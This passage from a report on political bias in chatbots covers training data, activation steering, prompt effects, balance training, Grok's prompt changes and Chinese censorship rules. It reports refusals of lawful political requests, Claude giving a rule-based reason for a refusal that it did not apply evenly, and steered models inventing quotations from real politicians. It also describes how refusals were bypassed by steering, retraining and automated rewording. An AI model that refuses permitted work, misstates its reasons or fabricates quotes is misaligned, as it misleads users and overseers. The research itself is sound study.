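| The Pile | Pythia, pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Example answers | OLMo 3, post-training | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
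| Preferred and rejected answers | OLMo 3, post-training | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

The post-training data contain less political content but are more lopsided. The true imbalance may be larger than the table shows, because on a test set of news articles the sorting method identified 75 percent of the right-leaning ones but only 59 percent of the left-leaning ones.

Ceron and colleagues then asked the models about 239 statements from European voting-advice websites. They compared the answers with the positions that the training documents took on eight issues, such as migration and welfare. OLMo 3 was the only one of the three models with data available from both stages. Its correlation, where 1 would be a perfect match, was already above 0.9 before post-training and rose to 0.96 after fine-tuning on example answers. This suggests that the leaning is there before post-training.

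The correlation is weaker evidence than it sounds because it rests on eight points, one for each issue. The four pretraining collections also agree with one another almost perfectly (0.96 on average), so a model would probably correlate well even with a collection it had never trained on. Ceron and colleagues acknowledge they have not shown that different data would produce a different model.

Comparing base models with finished chatbots should show whether the political leaning comes from later training, but base models are hard to test. The base models Rozado tested did not show the chatbots' left-wing leaning, but their answers were so incoherent that he considered the comparison inconclusive.

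In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) had the base and finished versions of Llama 3.1 8B continue 84 unfinished sentences instead of answering questionnaires. The base model wrote in whatever voice the opening suggested. It continued "Medicare for All would" with a warning of disaster for the American people, and "Abortion access in America should be" with "a right, not a privilege". The finished model always gave either a balanced description or arguments from several sides.

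Tam suggests that the left-wing leaning found in other studies may come from tests that force a model to agree or disagree. In the one model studied, post-training seems to have narrowed the range of political expression without moving it to the left.

Other comparisons found different results. *Benchmarking Gender and Political Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) cites earlier studies in which models trained to follow instructions leaned further left than their base versions. *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025) compared three base models with their instruction-trained versions and found that the training had a small or moderate effect on most questions, but reversed the leaning on a few, including one about stay-at-home parenting.

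Most plausibly, pretraining determines which way a model leans, while post-training makes its answers more consistent and sometimes strengthens the leaning. A proper test would require training the same model from scratch several times, each time on data with a different political mix. Waight and colleagues considered a similar experiment but ruled it out as too expensive.

Pretraining may be the source of the leaning. To explain why the text leans left, *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) points to English-language news, academic writing and social media, and to expert opinion that agrees with progressive positions on many issues. In its tests, the leaning was strongest in English, while answers in Turkish, Slovenian and Romanian were often more centrist or right-leaning.

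*On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) argues that a left-wing leaning is unavoidable in any model trained to be helpful, honest and harmless. Rozado's right-wing models show that developers can produce other leanings, but they do not refute this argument, because a right-wing model might be less honest or more harmful, and a political test would not detect that.

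### Steering a model while it runs

As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, called activations, and passes it to the next layer. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each list. Some combinations of these numbers track recognisable features of the text, so researchers can look for one that tracks party politics.

The simplest way is to run many left-wing and right-wing texts through the model, average the activations for each group, and subtract one average from the other. The result is a steering vector, *v*. While the model writes an answer, the researcher adds a multiple of *v* to the current activations, *h*:

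h′ = h + αv

α sets the strength of the steering, and a negative α steers the other way. Suppose a layer had only two numbers, which averaged (0.6, 0.2) for right-wing texts and (0.2, 0.2) for left-wing ones. Subtracting gives v = (0.4, 0). If the current activations are (0.3, 0.5), steering with α = 0.5 changes them to (0.5, 0.5), and α = −0.5 changes them to (0.1, 0.5). The second number stays the same because its average is the same for both sets of texts. Steering doesn't change the model's weights, so the model behaves as it did before once the researcher stops adding the vector.

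In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) used 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress to look for a party direction in Llama 3.1 8B. The difference between averages could tell a random Republican tweet from a random Democratic one only about 72 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Tam reached about 94 percent with a probe, a simple classifier that learns how much weight to give each of the 4,096 numbers, and used those weights as the steering vector.

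Tam then steered the model on 150 prompts, with a push 15 to 30 percent the size of the activations. The model completed "Medicare for All would" with praise for universal coverage when pushed left, and called the plan a nightmare for taxpayers when pushed right. Some ordinary advice also changed. Asked for the best places in the United States to move to, the model listed Austin and Portland when pushed left, and Oklahoma City and Omaha when pushed right. Its advice on cars and home energy showed no political shift.

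Steering also made the model invent quotations and attribute them to real people, usually ones whose politics matched the direction of the steering. In one case, it credited the Republican congressman Mo Brooks with a specific estimate of tax rises. Readers might find an answer with such quotations more convincing than a plainly partisan one.

In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam calls the shifts systematic and predictable but gives no overall success rate, and two of the five political examples do not fit that description. When steered right, the model warned against repealing Obamacare and argued that a larger Supreme Court would be constitutional. Tam acknowledges that steering sometimes produced left-wing text where right-wing text was expected, and the reverse. Deleting the party direction did not make the model neutral either, since its answer on Medicare for All remained conservative and its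 answer on repealing Obamacare leaned left.

The final run took more than 50 hours on a single high-end graphics processor, after over 1,000 hours of development. That is little computing by the standards of the field, but the method requires access to the model's internals. The developer and anyone who downloads an open model have that access, but customers of a closed chatbot do not.

Researchers can also steer models towards the centre. Nadeem, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Beyond Borders*, tried this on two models with about 7 billion weights each. They built their steering vectors from opposing versions of political compass statements. A political direction in one language may not match its counterpart in another, so they first rotated each language's activations to line up with English and then applied one shared vector. They steered more strongly when the model's confidence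 was higher. In their scores, negative numbers mean left or libertarian and positive numbers mean right or authoritarian.

| Language | Score before steering | Score after steering |
|---|---|---|
| Portuguese | −2.49 | −0.78 |
| Persian | −2.17 | −0.68 |
| English | −1.10 | −0.37 |
| Spanish | −0.03 | −0.01 |
| Thai | 1.36 | 0.46 |
| Zulu | 2.62 | 0.90 |

Steering cut most scores to about a third of their original size, whichever side they started on, and automatic checks found little loss of fluency. But in 18 of the 32 languages, the margin of error included zero before steering, so there was no clear leaning to correct. The researchers also derived the vectors from the same questionnaire they used to test them, so the study doesn't show whether the models would write more balanced essays or news summaries.

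### Instructions, examples and retrieved documents

Most people who use a chatbot can change only the text that goes into it, not its weights or activations. In *Political Plasticity*, Bianchi, Tiscornia and colleagues (2026) tested how much that text can affect a model's political answers. They asked a range of models 200 yes-or-no questions about economic and personal freedom, once with left-wing cues and once with right-wing cues, and measured how much the answers differed.

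The researchers first put political cues in the system prompt, either as a bare label ("left" or "right") or as a list of positions on nine topics such as gun control and climate change. Most models, including GPT-4.1, barely changed their answers, but Gemma 2 2B, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano changed many of theirs. The researchers then moved the cues into the user's message, where they placed four political questions, already answered from the left or the right, before the real one. These few lines of text were enough to shift most models' answers, mainly on economic questions, and more examples produced larger shifts.

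A further check undermines part of that result. When the researchers reworded the questions so that "yes" became the conservative answer, a model that had adopted a left-wing or right-wing position should have switched its answers to match. Most models shifted in the wrong direction, which suggests that the examples had affected how they filled in a questionnaire without giving them a coherent position. Only Gemma and the two GPT-5 models still moved as expected.

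In a final test, which mixed both wordings and used six languages, the GPT-5 models again shifted clearly and most of the others did not. Bianchi and colleagues conclude that system prompts are largely ineffective and that examples work. But their results fit at least as well with the idea that some models follow political cues wherever they appear, while others hardly follow them at all.

Other evidence suggests that system prompts can have a strong effect. Phan and colleagues used them to make a model write left-leaning and right-leaning answers, which they then used as training material. Waight and colleagues mention that xAI has acknowledged that a change to the software around its chatbot Grok steered it towards a particular political topic.

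Prompts seem less effective at producing balance. Phan and colleagues tested an instruction that Anthropic has published for making its Claude models even-handed. The tone became more even, but the answers became less helpful to about the same degree. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* cites research in which prompts meant to bring out conservative views still drew left-leaning answers.

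Some of this disagreement probably comes from the tasks. Many of the models Bianchi and colleagues tested were small, and all had to answer yes or no. A model that writes freely can follow a political instruction through its tone, emphasis and choice of facts, which a yes-or-no test would not record.

Retrieved documents can shift answers too. When Li and colleagues asked models about territorial disputes and gave the models state media articles from one of the countries involved, the answers moved towards that country's claims. The effect was strongest with English-language articles, which governments aim at foreign readers.

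### Training a model to treat both sides alike

Phan and colleagues begin by observing that a model can treat two sides differently without taking a position. In their main example, they asked GPT-5.5 to criticise Christianity and then Islam. It wrote a ten-point critique of Christianity, but refused to make a "blanket attack" on Islam and offered criticism of particular laws, movements and practices.

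In their test, the model argues for and against each topic in 50 opposing pairs, such as socialism and capitalism or Obama and Reagan. Another language model then scores the answers in two ways. "Sentiment consistency" measures whether the tone and framing match across a pair. "Helpfulness consistency" measures whether the answers give users what they asked for. Despite its name, it is an average over all the answers and does not compare the two sides. A model needs to do well on both, since it could be even-handed by hedging on everything, which is useless, or helpful by writing manipulative propaganda for any side.

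The researchers trained Qwen3-14B, an open model, on about 1,000 prompts, half of them for each goal. They kept the cost down with a method called LoRA, which trains a small set of extra weights and leaves the original ones alone. For each topic in the half that dealt with tone, Gemini 3.1 Pro had already written one left-leaning and one right-leaning answer. It then compared every new answer from Qwen with those two and placed it on a scale from 1 (left) to 5 (right). An answer at 3 earned the highest reward for balance. The software multiplied this by a separate reward for helpfulness:

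reward = balance × helpfulness

Because the software multiplied the two rewards, an evasive answer with a helpfulness reward close to zero got almost no total reward, however balanced it was. If the software had added them, the model could have scored fairly well by saying very little.

Qwen's sentiment consistency rose from 20.9 to 61.5 percent, and its helpfulness consistency from 51.6 to 95.1 percent. Grok 4.1 Fast, the best commercial model in the comparison, scored 47.4 and 87.6 percent. The researchers used a different judge, GPT-5.5, for the final results than for training, so the gains were not just a result of Qwen learning to satisfy its training judge.

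The improvement carried over to other tests. Qwen's score rose from 82 to 98 percent on a test, not designed by Phan and colleagues, of whether a model helps or refuses both sides of a dispute alike. Its choices between policy proposals also moved towards the centre, although nobody had trained it on such choices. The researchers also inferred from a series of trade-offs how much the model valued different people's lives. Before the training, it valued white people's lives above those of every other racial group, and afterwards the gaps were much smaller.

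The method has limits. A score of 61.5 percent leaves plenty of uneven framing, the topics come from American and other Western politics, and the tests cover only single exchanges. The definition of balance also depends on the two answers Gemini wrote. If the left-leaning answer is mild and the right-leaning one is extreme, the midpoint between them will be right of centre. Phan and colleagues checked for this kind of asymmetry but did not try answers written by people. They also note that the midpoint on an issue may not be where most of the public stands.

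The reward Phan and colleagues used could probably train a slant just as well. A developer would only have to change one setting slightly, so that answers at 2 or 4 get the highest reward instead of answers at 3. Phan and colleagues did not try this.

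## Have deployed chatbots been tuned to an owner's or a government's politics?

Researchers can fairly easily tilt a small model politically in a laboratory, but it is harder to find out whether companies have tilted the chatbots that millions of people use, because outsiders rarely see the settings or learn who changed them. Two cases are unusually well documented. After Elon Musk complained publicly about answers from Grok, the chatbot made by his company xAI, the company changed Grok's instructions. The Chinese government wrote its demands on chatbots into law.

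### Grok's instructions in 2025

Grok replies to users on X, Musk's social network, who often ask it to settle arguments. According to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, Musk advertised Grok as the most "based" chatbot, meaning the one least influenced by liberal opinion.

The earliest known political change to Grok's system prompt dates from February 2025, when the chatbot briefly blocked results containing accusations that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. xAI cofounder Igor Babuschkin said that an employee who had come from OpenAI had changed the prompt without approval (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*).

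In May, Grok began repeating the false claim that white South Africans are victims of a genocide. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* attributes this to an employee who acted alone in adding a warning about "white genocide" to the prompt. xAI quickly disabled the warning and soon began publishing Grok's system prompts.

The changes that summer followed complaints from Musk. In June, a user objected when Grok said right-wing violence in America was deadlier than left-wing violence, a claim several studies support. Musk accused the chatbot of "parroting legacy media" and promised a fix. By 6 July, Grok's prompt included an instruction to give "politically incorrect" answers. According to Fortune (2025), new instructions also required it to assume that some information from the media is biased.

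Grok's answers changed too. Under its May prompt, it declined to say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, because it lacked "neutral statistics". Under the July prompt, it answered that the left had been associated with more violent incidents. It told one user that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental", and cited the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. New England Public Media (2025) reported that after Grok named misinformation and disinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilisation, Musk promised to "fix that by morning". Grok's new answer was low fertility rates, one of Musk's concerns.

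Also in early July, Grok praised Adolf Hitler as an effective leader and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised and withdrew the instruction to be politically incorrect. On 11 July, it told Grok to act more independently and not to "blindly trust" secondary sources such as the mainstream media. On 15 July, it restored an earlier prompt that allowed politically incorrect answers.

### How far the prompts moved Grok

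The New York Times measured the effect by running Grok with system prompts that xAI had used on different dates and asking it 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) quotes the Times as reporting that by 11 July more than half of the answers had moved to the right, particularly those about government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination.

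Replaying old prompts is a good way to isolate their effect if the underlying model stays the same. The Times also tested "Unprompted Grok", a version for businesses that runs without these instructions. The Decoder reports that this version's answers were much more neutral and resembled those of ChatGPT and Gemini. This is strong evidence that the prompt caused most of the slant users saw on X. It also counts against Bianchi and colleagues' conclusion, based on yes-or-no questions, that system prompts have little effect.

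A prompt is a blunt tool, though. xAI presumably wanted neither the praise of Hitler nor the leftward shift on social issues.

The published prompts show what xAI told the finished model, but they would not reveal a political choice in the texts it trained on, the example answers xAI wrote, or the responses its raters rewarded. Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, shows the problem. When users asked what it thought about a controversial subject, it sometimes searched X for Musk's opinion first. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports that xAI did not attribute this to an instruction, but said the model had inferred that its views should match those of xAI or Musk. The company then added a line to the prompt telling Grok to rely on "independent analysis" and not on Musk's stated beliefs.

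Journalists have sometimes inferred from a chatbot's answers alone that it had been retuned. Grok once rated Musk a better role model than Jesus and a better pick than the quarterback Peyton Manning in the 1998 NFL draft. 404 Media's *Elon Musk Could 'Drink Piss Better Than Any Human in History'* concluded that somebody had "seemingly" reprogrammed it, which is plausible but unproven.

The record therefore documents Musk's complaints, the new prompts and the answers that followed, but no political selection of training data or rewards. The results for Unprompted Grok suggest that training had not given the model a strong right-wing leaning, at least as of mid-2025.

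### What Chinese law asks of a chatbot

China's rules for chatbots, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, took effect on 15 August 2023. Article 4 requires services to uphold "core socialist values". It bans content that incites people to overturn the socialist system, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity and social stability. Under Article 17, any service that could sway public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before launch. The Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet, runs the register. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* counts 611 services and 306 apps that had registered by November 2025.

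In February 2024, a Chinese standards committee defined what counts as a pass when testing AI models for "core socialist values." It told developers to prepare at least 500 questions that a model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer, including some about China's political system and history. A model had to refuse at least 95 percent of the first set and no more than 5 percent of the second. Developers could not meet this standard by blocking every mention of Chinese politics, so their models also needed acceptable answers.

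The CAC also checks compliance after launch, and by its own account its demands affect both the training data and the filters. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, quote its report on a campaign from April to July 2025. The CAC reported that the developer BaiChuan had stopped using "questionable data sources" and that the company 360 had improved its software for blocking politically sensitive content.

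### How the restrictions appear in answers

Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. The questions covered subjects the government was known to censor, such as protests and dissidents, along with some less sensitive ones. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60 percent of the time, DeepSeek about 36 percent, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 percent and ChatGLM 10 percent. No model from OpenAI or Meta refused more than 2.8 percent of the time.

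Some answers avoided the subject without refusing. Asked about internet censorship, one Chinese model replied that the government manages the internet "in accordance with the law", without mentioning the Great Firewall, which blocks foreign websites. Another described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize laureate whom China imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist, though that could be an ordinary error. About 22 percent of DeepSeek's answers were completely wrong, compared with about 8 percent for BaiChuan and ChatGLM, which was within the range of the Western models.

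Most of those models date from 2023. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested newer ones with 216 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity. They changed only the city names and the word for the government, so that the same request concerned China, a foreign democracy or an invented place. Four Chinese models refused 86 percent of the requests about China, 24 percent of those about a foreign democracy and 29 percent of those about an invented place. Kimi, for example, gave a detailed plan for a petition in a Canadian city, but refused and pointed to official channels when the researchers substituted Chinese cities.

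The models were also more reluctant to help people organise than to help them criticise the government. Across all three settings, they refused 54 percent of requests to mobilise people in support of the government, compared with 42 percent of requests that only criticised it. Earlier research found that human censors on Chinese social media similarly left up much harsh criticism but removed posts that could mobilise people.

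When Liu and colleagues repeated the test in Chinese, the models refused requests about China outright less often. They deflected more, by redirecting the user or giving heavily qualified help. Deflections, which a study counting only refusals would miss, made up 23 percent of the political answers in Chinese and 2 percent in English.

A third comparison used statements instead of requests for help. *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026) asked models to write social media posts based on 50 harmless facts, such as China's annual economic growth, and 50 well-supported claims that embarrass China, such as the mass detention of Uyghurs. The table shows how often each model wrote a post that kept the claim intact.

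| Model | Developer's country | Harmless facts | Claims critical of China |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | China | 96% | 18% |
| Kimi K3 | China | 88% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | China | 96% | 41% |
| GLM 5.2 | China | 99% | 92% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | United States | 95% | 77% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | United States | 98% | 90% |
| Claude Opus 5 | United States | 70% | 83% |

GLM 5.2 treated the two kinds of claim almost alike, which is surprising because its developer, Z.ai, works under the same law as DeepSeek. Z.ai also developed ChatGLM, which had the lowest refusal rate of the Chinese models in Pan and Xu's study. Pan and Xu point out that the version they tested came out before the 2023 rules took effect, which might explain its low rate. But GLM 5.2 came out years after the rules and is still an exception, so the company's own choices may matter more than the release date.

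### Deliberate tuning, Chinese text or caution?

Chinese models learn from a great deal of Chinese text, much of it already censored, so they might avoid certain subjects even if their developers didn't tune them to. If that were the main cause, they should avoid those subjects much more in Chinese than in English. All the models that Pan and Xu tested in both languages refused more often in Chinese, but the gap between languages was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and foreign models. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) found that DeepSeek refused about 31 percent of the time on subjects sensitive in China, in both English and Chinese, while GPT-5 refused 0.4 percent of the time.

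Censored training text also doesn't explain refusals well. A model trained mostly on state media should repeat the official line, as Waight and colleagues' model did after training on scripted news, but it has no obvious reason to refuse to answer. The training text probably accounts for some of the official phrasing, and later tuning and filters for most of the refusals. For example, a filter used by Moonshot, the company behind Kimi, blocked 55 of Quelle and colleagues' 200 prompts about China before the model could answer.

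Developers might also be cautious about requests that could get a user arrested. American models showed signs of this in Liu and colleagues' experiment, refusing 23 percent of requests about China and none about a foreign democracy. According to Fortune (2026), recent research gives no evidence that Beijing deliberately manipulated American models, so something else must explain this gap. The same degree of caution would explain little more than a third of the gap in the Chinese models.

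The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about content, looked for the same pattern in other countries. In March 2026, it asked ten models for protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and institutions in ten places. Five of them (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) enforce laws against criticising the authorities. The other five (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States) have no such laws or do not enforce them. *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) reports that the models refused 34 percent of the requests about the restrictive countries and 14 percent of the rest, though refusal rates differed widely between models.

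| Model | Refused, permissive places | Refused, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

DeepSeek does not stand out here, and its gap is smaller than Claude's. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote flyers against Donald Trump and King Charles every time the researchers asked, but never wrote one against Xi Jinping. When it refused to write one against Turkey's president, it sometimes claimed to follow a rule covering "any political figure, regardless of country". The Board warns that such explanations are unreliable, because a model can produce a plausible reason that did not affect its answer.

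Much of this is consistent with caution. Gemini 3 Pro mentioned Thailand's law against insulting the king, and other refusals mentioned danger to the people involved. The answers also showed little sympathy for the restrictive governments, since models that agreed to give an opinion were more likely to recommend supporting the permissive ones. The models were less likely to say there were good reasons to join a protest in a restrictive country, but they usually cited the risk.

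Local law cannot fully explain the refusals. The researchers sent every request from Australia, where Thai law does not apply. Claude Sonnet 4 also refused 47.5 percent of requests about Taiwan, whose authorities do not punish this kind of criticism, compared with 7.5 percent for the other four permissive places. The Board does not settle on a cause. Its test used only two kinds of critical material, both in English.

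Comparisons between groups of models need care. Liu and colleagues tested whether Chinese models were especially likely to refuse political requests, as opposed to other harmful ones, and found a gap of 18 percentage points. With only four models from each country, chance could easily have produced that gap, and it disappeared when they left out GPT-4o and Gemini. The city-name experiment is more convincing because it compares each model with itself. It shows that the word "Beijing" changes the answer, but it doesn't show who arranged that or at what stage.

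The evidence favours deliberate tuning as the main cause of the refusals in Chinese models. A law requires them, the regulator reports enforcing it, and neither the language of the training data nor ordinary caution explains how common they are. Pan and Xu reach a similar view but stress that their study cannot prove that the regulations caused the difference.

### Undoing the restrictions

Some Chinese developers publish their models' weights, so other people can try to remove the restrictions. In February 2025, the American company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek-R1 that it had trained further on questions about roughly 300 subjects that China censors. Perplexity reported that the new version answered such questions and that it reasoned about as well as the original.

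A model can be steered without retraining. *Refusal Steering* (2025) describes an open Qwen3 model that refused to say what young Chinese people think of their political system. With a steering vector applied, the model gave a balanced answer and did not switch to attacking China. This example is an illustration, so it does not show how often the method succeeds.

These repairs are possible because the models often contain the information they leave out of their answers. Liu and colleagues asked the Chinese models to classify requests instead of fulfilling them. Three of the four did so without refusing, and they correctly classified 95 percent of the purely critical requests as harmless opinion that would not mobilise anyone. The restrictions were also easy to get around. On a separate set of political requests, a program that searched for new wordings got answers to about three-quarters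 of those the Chinese models had first refused in English.

Restrictions can also spread from one model to another. Developers often train a small model on a larger one's answers, a process called distillation. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Naseh and others, which found that DeepSeek-R1's restrictions passed to models distilled from it. That suggests the restrictions come at least partly from training, because a filter on DeepSeek's own website would not pass to other models. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) provides further evidence. It identifies a feature, a recognisable pattern in a model's internal activity, for alignment with the Chinese government in both DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3. A company in another country that builds on such a model may therefore import its political limits without knowing it.

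### Do models in general take after their makers?

Grok and DeepSeek could be extreme cases of a common pattern. Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, asked 19 models from several parts of the world to describe 3,991 public figures, in up to six languages. In a new conversation, each model then rated how favourably its own description portrayed the person. Asking for descriptions is less artificial than using a questionnaire, but a model that describes a politician too favourably may also rate that description as neutral.

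American models answering in English portrayed Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists more favourably than Chinese models answering in Chinese did. The Chinese models portrayed Soviet, Russian, North Korean and Chinese leaders more favourably. Models from the same country also differed. Google's Gemini favoured people who supported progressive causes, while Grok favoured those who supported national sovereignty and central authority. Of the Chinese models, Baidu's was closer to the official outlook than Alibaba's, which may have been designed for an international market.

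The title overstates the study's findings, because the researchers measured the models' views and not their creators'. Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) also report in the preprint that the models from OpenAI and Anthropic resembled Grok, while Meta's resembled Gemini, which few people would have predicted from the companies' reputations. The team questioned the models in November and December 2024, before any of the prompt changes described above, so those changes cannot explain Grok's position. The researchers did not try to identify causes, since most developers disclose too little about how they build their models. Tijl De Bie, one of the researchers, told Dolan (2026, *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators*) that the effects may be relatively small in isolation but could add up as more people use chatbots.

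### What can be said about intent

In both of the main cases, the best evidence of intent comes from outside the chatbot. Musk announced that he would fix particular answers, and the answers changed. An owner who corrects answers one at a time until they match his own opinions is tuning toward a political outcome, even if he believes those opinions are true. Musk would not call this bias, since he describes Grok as politically neutral and "maximally truth-seeking", and in his view the fixes removed a slant the media had introduced.

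China's government set out its intent in Article 4, but the individual decisions are mostly hidden. Outsiders don't know which of DeepSeek's restrictions the regulator required and which the company added as a precaution. The case of GLM 5.2 suggests that developers have some choice in what they restrict.

Without records like these, it is hard to tell intent from the answers alone. Claude Sonnet 4 had a wider gap than DeepSeek-V3 in the Oversight Board's test, and no known law or order from an owner explains it. Judging intent is even harder for users, because the chatbot may misdescribe what it is doing. One of ChatGLM's standard replies when it refused Pan and Xu's questions was that it was sorry but, as an AI assistant, it could only provide "objective information".

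## Which way do today's chatbots lean, and how far can the tests be trusted?

The companies behind most popular chatbots say they want their models to have no political leaning. Researchers who test the models usually find one, most often to the left by American standards. But the tests range from multiple-choice quizzes to questions sent through real people's ChatGPT accounts, and the same model can look partisan in one test and balanced in another.

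### Questionnaires

The most common test is the political compass, the 62-statement questionnaire that Feng and colleagues gave to their partisan models. In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) gave 26 models this test and two similar questionnaires, SapplyValues and 8 Values. Each model took each questionnaire ten times. About 96 percent of the models landed in the quarter of the compass labelled left-wing and libertarian, and none landed on the right.

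The scores barely changed from one run to the next, but the researchers used a standard prompt throughout. The result therefore shows only that the models' scores are consistent under that prompt, and a different wording might have produced different scores.

The word "libertarian" is also misleading. SapplyValues measures views on state authority and cultural change on separate scales. The models' social scores on the compass had almost no correlation with the authority scale (0.05) but a fairly strong one with the cultural scale (−0.64). The compass therefore shows that the models are culturally progressive, but provides little evidence of how much power they would give the state.

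Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, deliberately varied the wording. They tested eight models from Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 families, which anyone can download, in 14 languages. For each version of each model, they sampled 300 combinations of language, instructions, answer format, order of options and other details. They tested all 62 statements with every combination and averaged the scores.

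Most of the models still scored as left-wing and libertarian on average. Changing the language often moved a score by 0.5 to 0.8 points on a scale from −10 to 10, which is enough to change a ranking of similar models but usually not enough to turn a left-wing score into a right-wing one. The way of asking may matter more. In a comparison in English, Qwen models scored 1.91 points further left on economics when they reasoned and wrote out an answer before choosing an option than when they chose directly. That figure is rough because only 12 prompts per model matched exactly.

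A model can also get a political score when its answers don't depend on the statements. Debevc and colleagues worked out the compass's unpublished scoring formula by submitting 372 random sets of answers to its website. They found that a model that always picks the first option, "strongly disagree", scores 0 on the economic scale and 4.36 on the social scale, which looks clearly authoritarian.

Researchers can cancel this effect by reversing the order of the options in some runs and averaging the results, but then a model that ignores the statements looks moderate. The smallest Gemma model scored close to the centre, and half of its answers pointed left, as they would if it had answered at random. 71 percent of the largest Gemma model's economic answers pointed left. A score near the centre may therefore mean that a model has moderate views or that it could not do the test.

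Some political disputes also don't divide into left and right. In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026) asked nine models about 24 issues, most of them international, such as who owns Crimea and whether China is justified in governing Tibet. They reworded the questions, reversed them, added arguments for one side or both, and translated them. The model's stance stayed the same through all these changes in 118 of the 216 model-issue pairs.

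Translating the questions had the largest effect. In disputes between countries with different languages, the models tended to support the country whose language the question was in. DeepSeek took the Chinese government's side on all five questions about China when asked directly in English, while the other models mostly opposed it. Some questions asked which of two countries was justified, making it hard for a model to answer "neither".

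### Votes in parliament

People who write a questionnaire may choose its statements badly. Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, used real motions instead: 2,701 from the Netherlands, 10,584 from Norway and 2,480 from Spain. They showed each model only the part of a motion that proposes an action, because the introduction often contains persuasive language. They told the model to vote for or against, and on Spanish motions it could also abstain, as Spain's members of parliament can.

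In all three countries, the models agreed most with left-wing parties and least with right-wing parties such as the PVV in the Netherlands, the Progress Party in Norway and Vox in Spain. When the researchers converted the votes into positions on two scales that political scientists use for European parties, the Dutch results looked more moderate. The models were close to the centre-left on economics, but on social and cultural questions they were nearer to mildly traditional parties such as the Christian Democrats than to progressive ones.

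A weakness in agreement rates may explain part of this difference. Motions tend to propose things that sound reasonable, and a model that usually answers "for" will agree most with whichever parties vote for the most motions.

A second experiment avoids the problem by comparing each model with itself. The researchers told the model that a particular party had proposed the motion, and measured how its support changed:

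party effect = % of motions supported with the party named − % supported with no party named

If a model supports 60 of 100 motions with no party named, and 52 of the same motions when the prompt attributes them to one party, the party effect is −8 percentage points. In all three countries, GPT-4o mini was less supportive of motions attributed to right-wing parties. GPT-3.5's support fell especially sharply when motions were attributed to the PVV or Vox.

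This is harder to defend than a left-leaning vote, because the text of the motion is identical. A defender could reply that a party's name helps predict how it would carry out a vague proposal, and that human legislators consider this too. The models were small or old, so the leading chatbots of late 2026 may not react the same way.

*Benchmarking Gender and Political Bias in Large Language Models* asked models to predict how members of the European Parliament had voted. The predictions were more accurate for left-wing and centrist groups than for others, but more accurate for the far right than for the far left. These differences may reflect the information the models have about each group more than a political leaning.

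### How Americans judge the answers

Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and had 10,007 Americans rate the answers in 180,126 comparisons. Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, reports that on 18 of the 30 questions people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans saw a left-wing slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw one in the models of seven companies. The Democrats' ratings are stronger evidence of a left-wing slant because Democrats had less reason to object to it.

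The companies differed widely. People rated OpenAI's models as four times as slanted as Google's, which on average they could not distinguish from neutral. The models from Musk's xAI had the second-largest slant to the left. Harrison's report dates from May 2025, before xAI rewrote Grok's instructions that summer.

When asked about the death penalty, one Alibaba model argued that it should be abolished because everyone deserves a second chance. It did not mention victims' families or deterrence, and people saw the answer as left-leaning. When models were told to be neutral, people found the answers less slanted, rated their quality higher and trusted them more.

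Ratings like these measure what people notice, so people can rate a slanted answer as fair because they don't know what it left out, or an accurate one as slanted because they dislike the facts. Hall acknowledges that an answer people consider neutral may be factually wrong, and that some facts and principles may matter more than appearing neutral.

### Everyday writing tasks

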